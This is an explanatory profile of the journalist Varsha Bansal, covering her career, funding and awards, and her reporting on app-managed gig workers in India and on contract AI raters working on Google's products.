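# Varsha Bansal: career and reporting on technology, labor and AI

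## Her career, outlets, fellowships and awards

Varsha Bansal is an independent journalist from India who covers technology and AI companies and their effects on workers. She began in business journalism and reported from Bengaluru on people who earn their living through apps. She now works from Los Angeles, where much of her reporting is about the people who train and check AI systems. Her stories have appeared in WIRED, The Guardian, TIME, Fortune, MIT Technology Review and Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West.

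A few terms recur in that work. A gig worker is someone a company pays by the task or shift through an app, usually without an employee's protections. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work, set pay, and rate or suspend workers. An AI rater is someone a company pays to judge, correct or rewrite an AI system's answers so that its developers can improve the system.

### Education, jobs and places of work

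Bansal holds a master's degree from Georgetown University in Washington, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Varsha Bansal*, a profile from 2022. She also worked in Washington as a reporter for Kiplinger, a personal finance magazine. That job came before her years at Indian newspapers, according to The Juggernaut's *Varsha Bansal*, an undated contributor page. Neither the degree nor the Kiplinger job has a published date, but the shared city suggests they were close together in time.

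In India she worked for The Economic Times and Mint, two of the country's biggest business dailies, mostly covering consumer internet companies such as the online retailer Flipkart and the ride-hailing company Ola. Her dates there are also uncertain. In January 2026 Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization that later funded her, said she had been a technology reporter for more than a decade, which would mean she started by early 2016. She had left staff work by June 2022, when the Pulitzer Center was describing her as independent.

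As a freelancer, she wrote mostly for publications outside India. In 2022 the Pulitzer Center called her a regular contributor to WIRED and also listed TIME, MIT Technology Review, Slate, Rest of World, Al Jazeera and the Indian magazine The Caravan among her outlets. A speaker biography from ARIJ, a network of Arab investigative reporters, also included Coda Story. Fortune was on the list by April 2024, and her profiles from 2025 on include The Guardian.

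She has also been visiting faculty at the Asian College of Journalism in India, according to her profile on Context, a news site that ran her work in March 2024. None of her other profiles mention the post, so it is unclear how long she held it.

Older profiles of Bansal place her in Bengaluru, and newer ones place her in Los Angeles. The 2022 profiles use Bengaluru's older name, Bangalore, as did the Pulitzer Center in June 2024, while Context's page, from about spring 2024, uses Bengaluru. In August 2024 she began a fellowship at Columbia University in New York, which lasted an academic year. Tech Policy Press' contributor page, *Varsha Bansal*, which was online by September 2025, lists her in Los Angeles, as do both fellowship announcements from January 2026. She therefore moved from Bengaluru to Los Angeles at some point between June 2024 and September 2025.

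### Four fellowships and the money behind them

Four fellowships have supported Bansal's freelance work since 2022. A reporting fellowship gives a journalist money and support for a fixed period, and can come from a university, a nonprofit or a foundation. Bansal's fellowships paid for quite different things.

The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism and is separate from the Pulitzer Prizes, chose her for its first class of AI Accountability Fellows. The class, announced on June 1, 2022, had ten journalists on four continents, who were given eight months to investigate how AI was affecting their communities (Pulitzer Center, 2022). The fellows had proposed their own projects, and hers was about the effect of AI on gig workers in India. Besides money, the Pulitzer Center offers its AI fellows mentorship, training and a group of peers. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the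 Press (RCFP) announced that it would also give the first class free legal help, including having its lawyers vet stories. That help may have mattered as much as the grant to a freelancer writing about large companies without a newsroom lawyer.

The amount of Bansal's grant is not public. Hilke Schellmann, a New York University professor in the same class of fellows, received $20,000 for work on AI in hiring, according to NYU Journalism's *Prof. Hilke Schellmann is an inaugural AI Accountability fellow at the Pulitzer* (2022). Schellmann's grant is a fair guide to the size of Bansal's, though amounts may have varied by project.

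Bansal held the Knight-Bagehot Fellowship at Columbia in 2024-25. It pays experienced journalists to study business and does not require them to produce a particular story. *Columbia names 24-25 Bagehots* (Roush, 2024) listed her among ten fellows who would spend nine months from August taking graduate courses, mainly at Columbia's schools of business and journalism. Fellows also attend weekly seminars with executives and with experts on technology and finance. The seminars are off the record, according to the call for the following year's class (Opportunity Desk, 2024), so fellows can learn how companies make decisions but cannot quote the speakers.

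The Knight-Bagehot is also the most generous of the four, based on the available figures. The class before Bansal's received full tuition and a $60,000 stipend, according to Columbia Journalism School's *Columbia Announces 2023-2024 Knight-Bagehot Fellows in Economics and Business Journalism* (2023). Opportunity Desk lists $70,000 plus tuition for the class after hers. Bansal's class presumably received an amount in that range.

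Bansal received two more fellowships within a week of each other in January 2026. On January 15, Omidyar Network named her one of nine Reporters in Residence, a program for freelancers that it has run since 2023. The six-month residency provides travel expenses, access to the organization's staff and partners, and a stipend, which Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program* describes as monthly. The reporters keep full editorial control. Bansal's assigned subject was the human cost of AI development for vulnerable populations. Omidyar Network now lists her among its previous residents.

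On January 20, Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication about technology and democracy, announced its 2026 fellows. It received more than 2,200 applications for ten places (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows*). The program supports independent reporting, opinion and analysis, and is open to lawyers and researchers as well as reporters. The announcement does not include the amount each fellow receives.

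Most of this money ultimately comes from foundations. The Open Society Foundations funded the Pulitzer Center's AI network. An endowment from the Knight Foundation supports the Columbia program, which also relies on grants from other foundations, corporations and publishers. Tech Policy Press credits foundations and individual donors for its funding. Freelancers sell stories one at a time, which makes it hard to finance an investigation that needs months of interviews. It is not surprising that a reporter with Bansal's subject has repeatedly returned to this source.

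Omidyar Network, one of her funders, is not neutral about technology. Its stated mission is to steer the digital revolution toward "shared power, prosperity, and possibility", and it presented the 2026 class as one that would closely examine who holds power in AI. Editorial control protects a reporter from interference once the residency has begun, but the funder still chooses the reporters, and a funder with that mission will probably favor those who are already critical of technology companies.

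On November 22, 2025, nearly eight weeks before Omidyar Network announced Bansal's residency, The Guardian published her story about AI workers who warn their families off AI. The Pulitzer Center also funded a project that she had proposed. The foundations probably paid her to do more of what she was already doing, though it is still useful to know who funded a given story.

### Awards

All of Bansal's prizes so far have been for her reporting on Indian gig workers. Her first recognition came in 2023, when One World Media, a London organization that gives awards for coverage of the global south, longlisted her for International Journalist of the Year. Chibuike Nwabuko reported the ten names in the Sundiata Post, listing Bansal as a freelance journalist alongside Alex Crawford of Sky News and David Pilling of the Financial Times, among others. The awards drew more than 600 submissions across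 all categories that year. A year later, Bansal's profiles still mentioned only the longlisting, so she seems to have gone no further.

Bansal won One World Media's freelance award in 2024, in a year with more than 500 entries from 117 countries. She received it at a ceremony in London on June 19. Pulitzer Center (2024) calls the prize Freelancer of the Year, while her own later biographies call it Freelance Journalist of the Year. The Center's announcement links the award to her fellowship and names one story, "Gig Workers Are Being Stabbed, Beaten, and Abused in India", about violence against app-based drivers, which WIRED published with the Center's support. It is not clear from the announcement whether the judges considered only that story or a wider body of work.

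The South Asian Journalists Association (SAJA), a professional group in the United States, gave Bansal its award for Outstanding Business Reporting. The category covers business, technology and economics reporting about South Asia or its diaspora. Her biographies link the prize to her work on how technology affects Indian gig workers but do not include the year.

Bansal most likely won SAJA's business prize in 2024, though the year is a deduction. SAJA's *Past Award Winners* has a gap from 2021 to 2024. Talking Biz News reported that a Washington Post team won the prize in 2022, and *2023 SAJA Award Winners* (Zaveri, 2023) lists Katie McQue as the 2023 winner. Three Reuters journalists won in 2025, according to *SAJA's 2025 Journalism Award Winners and Finalists* (Zaveri, 2025). That leaves 2021 and 2024. The biography that Roush published in April 2024 mentions her One World Media longlisting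 but no SAJA award, and a reporter who had already won a prize would be unlikely to mention only a longlisting. SAJA hands out its awards in the autumn, so a 2024 win would have come too late for that biography.

SAJA's 2025 rules limited this category to work from American or Canadian outlets. If the same rule applied when Bansal won, she won for something she wrote about Indian workers for a North American publication, which would be typical of her freelance career.

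### From startups to the people who train AI

Bansal has changed beats twice. The order below is inferred from the dates of her stories and profiles, not from her own account of why she changed.

Bansal began by covering companies. At Indian dailies she wrote about startups such as Flipkart and Ola, a beat The Juggernaut's page calls "the new economy". By 2022 she was writing about workers. The Pulitzer Center described her that year as curious about technology's intended and unintended consequences for people, and ARIJ listed human rights, gender and culture among her subjects, along with business.

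Bansal came to AI through her reporting on the gig economy. Her Pulitzer project dealt with how AI affects workers through software that directs drivers and sets their pay for each trip. The workers whose judgments go into building AI are a closely related subject, since they and gig drivers both often do piecework at a distance from the company that benefits.

That step shows in her published work by 2025. *Meet the AI workers who warn family not to use AI* (Bansal, 2025) opens with Krista Pawloski, who assesses AI-generated text, images and video through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where companies hire people for small tasks. Bansal has also reported on the raters who work on Google's AI. Her biographies changed over the same period. In 2024 Roush described her as writing about "technology, AI, labor and human rights", and by January 2026 her biography said she "investigates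 AI companies".

Bansal's year at Columbia came between her prizes for gig-work reporting and her stories about AI workers. The business school may have contributed to the change in subject, but the move to the United States may have mattered more, since it put her closer to the companies and to the American workers they hire. Timing is the only evidence for either explanation. Her work also covered other subjects before and after the change. She was already reporting on Indian political parties' use of social media influencers in March 2024, and she has since written about AI companies themselves and about nursing.

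Other journalists also cover this beat. Aaron Mok, in Bansal's Omidyar Network class, set out to cover the hidden labor and gig work behind AI. Among the 2026 Tech Policy Press fellows, Lam Le has reported on gig workers in Southeast Asia, and Tatiana Dias has investigated labor rights violations in the AI industry. Dias did that work on a later round of the Pulitzer Center fellowship that Bansal held in 2022.

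## Reporting on gig workers in India: drivers, beauticians and the apps that manage them

Bansal's awards are for her stories about Indian workers managed mostly by apps. Four of these stories are most relevant here. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review published her story on Uber's facial recognition. In 2023, WIRED published one on violence against drivers and another on beauticians at Urban Company, which sends workers to customers' homes. In April 2024, Rest of World published her story on health insurance at Swiggy, a food delivery company.

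The stories on Uber and on violence came out of Bansal's Pulitzer Center fellowship. The Urban Company and Swiggy stories cover the same subject but appeared well after the fellowship ended.

### Uber's selfie checks

To keep working, Uber drivers have to pass a face check called Real-Time ID Check, which Uber introduced in the United States in 2016 and in India in 2017. The app asks a driver for a selfie, sometimes several times a day. Microsoft software turns the face into a set of points, which Uber's system compares with the photo on file. Before the Indian launch, Biometric Update's *Uber India to introduce real-time facial recognition feature for drivers* reported that Uber would temporarily suspend an account after a mismatch while it investigated. Bansal does not say in her story how close the match has to be.

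Bansal's *Uber’s Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022) describes how Adnan Taqi, a driver in Mumbai, lost access to his account for 48 hours after the app requested a selfie around dusk. Days later, he was locked out for a week after another selfie, which he blames on his hair and a few days' stubble. He said he drove 18 hours at a stretch, and sometimes 24, to make a living, so nine days without the app was a serious loss. More than a dozen drivers told Bansal that they had to find better light to avoid a lockout, including one in Hyderabad who would pull over and stand under a streetlight.

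There are technical reasons to believe them. Jernej Kavka, a consultant with access to the same Microsoft software, told Bansal that a beard can hide where the chin is and that poor light makes edges hard to detect. She also cited a 2021 audit by the researchers Smriti Parsheera and Gaurav Jain, who ran four commercial face tools on photos of 32,184 Indian election candidates. Microsoft's tool did worst, failing to find a face in more than 1,000 photos, or just over 3%. But finding a face is a different task from matching two photos of the same person, so the audit does not show how often Uber's check fails.

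Uber did not answer Bansal's questions before publication. Afterwards it said that facial recognition alone could not deactivate a driver's account, that at least two people review each flagged mismatch, which takes less than 25 seconds, and that the tool can handle changes in hair. Uber also said it tests the product for fairness across skin complexions, sends several warnings before deactivating an account and lets drivers appeal. Microsoft declined to comment. MIT Technology Review added Uber's response to the story and, because of it, cut the opening anecdote about one driver.

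Uber's answer and the drivers' accounts could both be at least partly true, since "deactivation" may mean permanent removal, while Taqi described temporary locks. But a 25-second review does not easily explain a 48-hour lockout, unless the reviewers agreed with the software or the lock had some other cause. Uber has cited another cause in at least one case. In a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms linked to AI, a driver named Srikanth said he had gone to an Uber office every day for 25 days to get his account back. Uber denied that facial recognition was responsible and said he had repeatedly broken its guidelines.

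Drivers often cannot settle such a question because the app does not tell them enough. Samantha Dalal, who studies how workers understand algorithmic systems, told Bansal that Uber could add an explanation to the notice. Uber said drivers in the UK and the EU can choose to have a person check their selfie instead of the software. Bansal mentions no such option for drivers in India in her story.

### How far a survey of 150 drivers goes

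The best-known finding in the Uber story is that almost half of 150 surveyed drivers had been locked out, temporarily or permanently, because of a problem with a selfie. Bansal explained how she got this figure in *How I Investigated the Impact of Facial Recognition on Uber Drivers* (2023), a guide for other journalists on the Pulitzer Center's site.

She first spent weeks asking unions to put her in touch with drivers who had lost access, without success. She then wrote a short questionnaire and translated it into Hindi, Telugu, Kannada and Punjabi. She posted it in the unions' WhatsApp and Telegram groups, some with thousands of members, but got only one or two replies. At Bengaluru's airport, Uber representatives stopped her from talking to waiting drivers, though she left with a few phone numbers. She got the rest of her responses through journalism students in other cities, union heads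 she pressed to share the link, and her own calls to drivers.

Bansal had wanted a random sample but did not get one. Drivers who had lost work to the selfie check had more reason to fill in a form about it than other drivers, and union leaders may well know the drivers with grievances. The 50% figure therefore doesn't show that 300,000 of Uber's roughly 600,000 drivers in India had lost access. But the survey does show that the problem went well beyond the couple of cases that had made news in 2021.

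How Bansal cleaned the data also affects the figure, though probably not by much. From roughly 250 responses, she removed 85 from drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, along with duplicates and drivers who had answered yes but then described something other than facial recognition. Those mistaken yeses should arguably have been kept as noes. She removed only about 15 responses for reasons other than Ola, so counting them all as noes would lower the share only from about 50% to 45%. Rebelo (2025), in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, a paper for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, gives the original total as 300, which could put the share as low as 35%. Rebelo interviewed Bansal, but Bansal's own total dates from two years earlier and is probably more accurate.

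The survey gives weaker evidence about causes. Many drivers suspected a haircut, a shave or a new beard, and about a quarter blamed low light. Others had scratched cameras on cheap phones. The drivers were guessing, because they could not see how the software had scored them. Bansal hypothesized that the software had been trained on too few diverse faces, but a survey of Indian drivers alone could not test this. Parsheera thought it possible but said that lighting, camera angle and aging might also contribute.

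### Violence and the missing complaints desk

Taqi had also complained that Uber's helpline kept telling him the server was down. Being unable to reach anyone is more dangerous after an assault. Bansal wrote about assaults on drivers in an April 2023 WIRED story, which covered an Uber driver attacked by muggers and an Ola driver beaten into a coma. According to the Pulitzer Center, the story also included data on reported incidents and described religious discrimination.

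Aayush Rathi, a researcher at the Centre for Internet and Society in India, told Bansal that a responsive way for gig workers to complain was "completely absent", although companies managed to respond to customers. The centre's note on the story, *Gig Workers Are Being Stabbed, Beaten, and Abused in India* (2023), also quotes someone calling it alarming that one in three workers fear robbery or assault on the way to work. That figure is hard to apply to gig workers in general without knowing who was asked and how.

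Fairwork, a research project coordinated partly from Oxford, scored 11 Indian platforms a year later, in 2024, using evidence from documents, worker interviews and the companies themselves. SabrangIndia's *Only 2 Out of 11 Ecommerce Platforms Have Minimum Wage Policy* (2024) reported that seven of them could prove they provided adequate safety equipment and regular safety training. Uber and Ola were not among the seven. They may have had such policies and not supplied proof, but a company with a good safety program would have little reason to hide it.

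The lack of recourse was still a complaint in January 2026. Raju Kumar, who delivers food for Swiggy's competitor Zomato in New Delhi, said that one customer complaint or a "random ID block" could end his job without notice (DW, *India's gig workers fight for fair treatment and benefits*, 2026).

### Urban Company's targets for beauticians

Urban Company attracted women by promising that they could choose their hours. In her August 2023 WIRED story, "Urban Company lured women into the gig economy—then pushed them out", Bansal described how that choice shrank. According to Rebelo's summary, she found that the company set targets salon workers could not meet and that an app feature assigned them jobs automatically.

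Bansal recalled to Rebelo that the company had argued a worker allowed to choose might miss an important booking and the income from it. Her objection was about control, and she said the loss of flexibility was worse for women, who tend to have other responsibilities.

In 2024, Urban Company permanently blocked a beautician's account if she refused more than five jobs assigned by the app in a month, according to BehanBox's *Chandrika and many like her pay a terrible cost for flexi work* (2024). The rules may have been different when Bansal wrote her story. The penalty was meant to discourage last-minute cancellations, but when an algorithm picks the jobs, a beautician will sometimes refuse work she would never have chosen. A leader of one gig workers' union told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, that women had joined on a promise of jobs within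 five kilometers and were now being sent much farther.

A worker whose customer rating drops can also lose access to the app temporarily, and permanently if she does not improve, according to Context's *Women at India's Urban Company fight for rights* (July 2024). Workers told Context that they had paid the equivalent of two months' salary to start on the app, so a woman blocked early may not have earned that back.

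Urban Company's main public defense is that it pays well. According to Outlook Business' *Urban Company Gig Worker Makes Rs 26,271 a Month on Average*, its chief executive, Abhiraj Singh Bhal, said that workers earned an average of 26,271 rupees a month after costs between April and December 2024, and about 49,318 if they worked full time. Fairwork's 2024 ratings partly support the company. Urban Company was one of only two platforms with a policy guaranteeing the local minimum wage after costs, and it got credit for letting workers appeal disciplinary decisions. But this doesn't really rebut Bansal's story, because the average probably leaves out women who have lost their accounts, and workers can earn a decent hourly rate and still have very little say over their hours.

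Before Urban Company's share listing in 2025, a dozen workers told Context that they feared conditions would get worse under new shareholders. The company did not respond to questions about whether it had told workers about the planned listing. In July 2025 Decode, part of the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, reported that Urban Company had used AI to make workers' profile photos look more "professional" without their consent.

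### Swiggy's points for health insurance

Swiggy's system is the easiest of these to explain because its thresholds are public. Since 2023, Swiggy has ranked its riders every week. Riders earn one point for each "perfect" order, and their total determines which insurance they get. The types of insurance below come from Bansal's *This delivery app takes away health insurance when workers don’t meet quotas* (2024), and the points come from SabrangIndia.

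| Rank | Points in a week | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 70 or more | Health cover for the rider and family, plus accident cover |
| Silver | 50 to 69 | Health cover for the rider only, plus accident cover |
| Bronze | Under 50 | Accident cover only |

A rider who completes 12 perfect orders a day, six days a week, earns 72 points, two more than gold requires. If three of those orders are not perfect, the total is 69 and the rider's family loses its health cover. If the rider instead misses two of the six days with a fever, the total drops to 48, which means bronze, and the rider loses health insurance, assuming that cover follows the weekly rank.

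Bansal's story drew on accounts from 40 riders in Delhi, Mumbai, Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Jaipur. Twenty-six of them (65%) called the system unfair, and more than half wanted to return to the old one, which gave everyone the same cover. Forty riders are too few to show how riders across the fleet feel, especially if those with complaints were more willing to talk.

The sample matters less here than in the Uber story because Swiggy confirmed the main point. It had declined to take part in the story, but a day after publication Swiggy (2024) explained its insurance in a post. Every rider has accident cover from the first order, including up to 200,000 rupees for hospital treatment and 1 million for death or disability. Riders with "higher engagement" also get up to 100,000 rupees for other hospital stays, and the same for dependents. Swiggy pays all the premiums. The post does not mention points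 or ranks.

Swiggy's reason was that riders come and go. It had insured 1.2 million people over the past year, but only about 350,000 were delivering on a given day. That is a fair reason not to give full cover to someone who works for a weekend, but it does not explain why a regular rider should lose cover over one bad week. A count over several months would separate the two groups better. In 2024 Fairwork credited Swiggy with protecting the standing of workers who give notice before taking a break, but workers who suddenly fall ill can seldom do that.

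That August, Rani Srikumar, a member of the lower house of India's parliament, asked whether the government knew of a recent report that a food delivery company had tied insurance to performance targets. She was probably referring to Bansal's story, though she named neither Bansal nor Swiggy. The Ministry of Labour and Employment replied in *Target Performance Based Insurance Claim* (2024) that it had no such report. It pointed to the Code on Social Security, a 2020 law that provides for health and accident benefits for gig workers but had not yet taken effect. By early 2026, the government had published draft rules on insurance for platform workers under the Code.

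SabrangIndia also presented two Indian states as models for fixing the problem, although both had acted before Bansal's story. Rajasthan passed a law in 2023 to create a welfare fund, paid for by a charge on platform transactions. Karnataka announced free life and accident insurance worth 400,000 rupees for gig workers. Karnataka's plan would not help a bronze rider with a fever, who already has accident cover but lacks cover for illness.

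### Who has used the stories since

The Uber survey has had the widest influence of Bansal's reporting on gig workers. By her account, it prompted the Telangana Gig and Platform Workers Union to start collecting its own data on lockouts with Biju Mathew, a co-founder of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance. The union and Mathew planned to petition Uber to stop blocking drivers without a proper reason. The union's founder, Shaik Salauddin, has often presented Bansal's figures at conferences. Her 2023 account mentions no change in Uber's policy.

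Some coverage omitted the survey's limitations. In an article held in the AI Incident Database, the Hindi edition of News18 introduced the survey as a report by MIT, which makes a magazine's work sound like academic research. The database's own entry, *Incident 418*, describes the lockouts more cautiously, as "allegedly" due to facial recognition.

Rebelo uses the Uber, Urban Company and Swiggy stories to teach other journalists, and recommends surveys like Bansal's when a company will not disclose how its system works. Bansal also told Rebelo about a lead involving a government app that handled payments for workers in India's rural jobs program. An unnamed engineering student said that his team had built the app at a hackathon and that officials deployed it before it fully worked. Confirming his account would take documents or a second member of the team.

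## Reporting on the people who train and check AI

Bansal published three stories about AI raters in the autumn of 2025. The Guardian ran the first on September 11. It drew on accounts from ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. The workers rated Google's chatbot Gemini and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. WIRED published the second, "Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions", on September 15. The third, published in The Guardian on November 22, was about AI workers who warn their families against using AI.

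GlobalLogic is a contractor whose employees do AI work for another company. It also brought in raters through staffing agencies, so there were two companies between those raters and Google.

### From the task to the rating

Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic put its first 25 "super raters" on Google's AI products in May 2023. Super raters usually have a master's or doctoral degree, while generalist raters do similar work for less pay. Ricardo Levario, one of the first 25, had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade. He often graded and rewrote AI answers, and he also drafted instructions for training Google's products.

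In a typical task, a rater sees a user's question and an AI system's answer. The rater follows written guidelines to check the answer for qualities such as factual accuracy, tone and relevance, then scores or rewrites it. Employers also grade the raters. GlobalLogic expected 97% accuracy from its content moderators, according to Fraizer. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes an account from a GlobalLogic worker in Texas who had the same target. The worker said there was almost no training and that the guidelines did not cover the range of answers raters saw.

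Many tasks come with an "average estimated time". A fact-checker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, had five minutes per task and told the union's researchers that she felt "like a factory worker for knowledge". A worker at Telus, another contractor, said that workers who spent ten minutes on a task estimated at five were paid for only five. GlobalLogic may not have had the same rule.

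The time limits worried raters most when they did not know the subject. One told The Guardian that she felt pressure to work faster while editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Tangermann writes in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* that she imagined a newly diagnosed person reading them in a car. Other raters without special expertise had to check answers about astrophysics and architecture.

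In December 2024, Google told GlobalLogic that raters should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relied on internal guidance that TechCrunch had seen. The earlier guidelines had told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or math. The new ones told them to rate the parts they understood. A generalist editing cancer advice was therefore probably following these rules rather than one manager's careless instructions.

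Some tasks involve disturbing material. Rachael Sawyer, a generalist rater who started at GlobalLogic in spring 2024, told The Guardian that she had no warning of it, that nobody asked her to sign a consent form when she joined, and that neither her job title nor the job description mentioned content moderation. She told Fraizer that she worked on filtering out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. At some point she received a waiver about the risk to her mental health. She refused to sign it, and GlobalLogic seems to have let the matter go. The two accounts are compatible if she received the waiver after she started.

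A rater at Cynet, another GlobalLogic subcontractor, said that for a long time raters had no real choice about working on queues that included suicide, mutilation and child abuse, because asking for a transfer looked bad. Later, she said, managers told the subcontracted raters that they had to sign a form agreeing to work on sensitive topics. Anyone who wanted to leave a task still had to ask a team lead.

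### Pay for direct hires and everyone else

According to the WIRED story, super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour if GlobalLogic hired them directly and $18 to $22 if they came through another firm. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) attributes the comparison to a worker, so it is testimony rather than a payroll record.

Bansal's pay figures in WIRED are close to what Fraizer had reported four months earlier. WIRED's figures show subcontracted raters earning 64% to 69% of what direct hires did, and Fraizer had put their share at around two-thirds. Bansal and Fraizer may have spoken to some of the same people, but the match is still reassuring.

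| Group | Hourly pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalLogic raters in general | $16 to $21 | The Guardian, cited by Tangermann |
| Generalist raters, starting pay | $16 | Fraizer |
| Super raters | $20 or more | Fraizer |
| Super raters hired directly | $28 to $32 | WIRED, cited by Goreja |
| Super raters hired through other firms | $18 to $22 | WIRED, cited by Goreja |
| US data workers at 28 firms, median | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |

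The Guardian's pay range, from $16 for a generalist to about $21 for a super rater, is most likely starting pay. That would explain why it is lower than WIRED's, even though Bansal wrote both stories and they appeared four days apart.

At full-time hours, a gap of $10 an hour comes to about $20,800 a year, and benefits widen it further. A Digitive worker on Google projects said she got no holiday pay, sick time or other paid leave. A rater whom WIRED called Alex, who had secured a full-time position at GlobalLogic, estimated that nearly 80% of her colleagues on the project were still on contract without benefits or paid leave.

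### The layoffs and the automatic rater

More than 200 raters lost their jobs in August 2025, according to the WIRED story. Andrew Lauzon, who had joined GlobalLogic in 2024, got his termination email on August 15. He asked for a reason, and the company cited a "ramp-down on the project".

Many of the workers believed that GlobalLogic was punishing them for complaining about pay and conditions. The evidence that it retaliated against the group as a whole is fairly weak. Hundreds of raters had already lost their jobs in early 2025, and according to Fraizer, the workforce fell from 1,800 in January to about 1,400 by May. The August cuts continued that decline, which a shrinking project would also explain. Showing retaliation would require knowing whether GlobalLogic let union supporters go at a higher rate than other raters, and there are no public figures on that.

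WIRED was careful about this, using "amid" in its headline, but some retellings were less careful. Mind Matters' *Hundreds of Google workers fired after lodging complaints* implies that everyone laid off had complained.

WIRED reported another possible motive. Internal documents it had reviewed suggested that GlobalLogic was developing AI that could automate rating, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Goreja, summarizing the same story, describes it as a Google system that GlobalLogic was training. A Digitive worker on Google projects independently told the union's researchers that some tasks "were literally about rating AI tasks". Together, the documents and the worker's account make it likely that raters were helping to train an automatic rater. They do not show that it was good enough to replace anyone by August, or that it affected who lost their jobs.

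### Complaints to the labor board

The evidence of retaliation is stronger for a few organizers. Their cases went to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces employees' right to discuss their working conditions and act on them together, with or without a union.

GlobalLogic's raters began working with the Alphabet Workers Union in early 2024. On January 21, 2025, Levario and other members used the company's internal social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic restricted those channels. Levario then sent a whistleblower complaint to Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources answered it at 8:59 on a Monday morning, and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job. According to Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, Levario said the company told him he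 had broken the new policy.

Fraizer describes the policy as a ban on using the social channels at all during working hours, which may be legal. The union told the NLRB that GlobalLogic banned talk of wages in those channels while allowing other non-work topics, which would generally be illegal. A recording supports the union's version. In it, a manager encourages staff to keep chatting about movies and pets but calls talk of "money and days off and benefits" inappropriate to share with everyone.

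GlobalLogic fired at least two more people in the following months. Michael Bailey recorded a disciplinary meeting at which a team leader told him to choose whether to "comply". He shared the audio in a private chat for union members. A leader who had got into the chat saw it, and the company fired him. The company fired another worker after she warned colleagues that they might lose the right to join a union if they took on management duties.

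The union filed its first charge on February 18, 2025, alleging retaliation and coercive rules by GlobalLogic and Hitachi as joint employers. NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) shows that the union amended the charge on May 30 and that the case was still open that December. The union also filed another charge on May 30, over a dismissal, which was open in April 2026, according to a separate NLRB record with the same title. These two charges are presumably the complaints by "at least two" workers that WIRED mentioned. An individual in Florida filed a charge with similar allegations on December 12, 2025, three weeks after Bansal's last story. It was still open in November 2026, according to NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025).

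None of the three dockets lists a decision, so the allegations remain unproven, though the dockets do not record every step in a case. Part of the delay may be due to President Trump's firing of a board member, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025, which left the board without enough members to rule. But the agency's staff investigate a charge long before it reaches the board, and the board was deciding cases again by April 2026.

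Even if the workers won, it would cost GlobalLogic little. Eidelson notes that the agency can order a company to change its policies or rehire people with back pay, but cannot impose punitive damages.

### Who the employer is

Google has given much the same answer each time. It told both Bloomberg and The Nation that "these individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet," Google's parent company. Courtenay Mencini, a Google spokesperson, told WIRED that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation and had not commented on the layoffs when Goreja wrote, so its side of the story comes mostly from recordings and from dismissed workers' accounts of the reasons they were given.

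No charge in the GlobalLogic cases names Google. In a case involving another contractor, however, the NLRB ruled on April 8, 2026, that Google and Accenture Flex were joint employers of a group of writers and designers who produced content for Google, and it ordered Google to bargain with their union. Google had argued that it no longer set standards for those workers' wages or benefits, but the board refused to reconsider the issue, partly because Google had not raised the change before the board's earlier order, according to the human resources association SHRM.

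Google said it would appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* explains that the ruling also gave Google a way into federal court, because a company must refuse to bargain before it can contest a union's certification there. A court set aside an earlier ruling on a different group of Google contractors.

The Accenture ruling does not settle who employs GlobalLogic's raters, since the answer depends on what Google controls at each contractor. Google's instruction about skipping prompts shows that it decided how raters did at least some of their work. There is less evidence that it set their pay. The raters evidently thought Google had some influence over pay, because they addressed the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* to Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as well as to GlobalLogic's executives.

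### How the accounts compare with a survey of 160 workers

The union and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 firms, so the results help show whether the problems Bansal reported were limited to GlobalLogic.

Of the 69% of survey respondents who had time estimates, more than half said the estimates were often too short to do a task accurately. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Employers had asked 70% to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. Median pay was $15 an hour, which suggests that GlobalLogic's raters were better off than many others in the industry. Only 30% said they were paid while waiting for tasks.

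The union has a stake in these results. When it published the survey, it was organizing GlobalLogic's raters and had already filed two charges against the company. Its president, Parul Koul, called organized labor the answer to "organized greed" in the Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025). The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks. The sample therefore probably leans toward people with grievances, as Bansal's survey of Uber drivers did.

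The report also contains some careless errors in its numbers. It gives the share of respondents who worry about money often or sometimes as 86%, but the two groups add up to 89%. It describes 31% as "nearly a quarter" and lists independent contractors as 23% of the sample in one place and 19% in another. These errors don't change the overall picture, but the percentages are best read as approximate.

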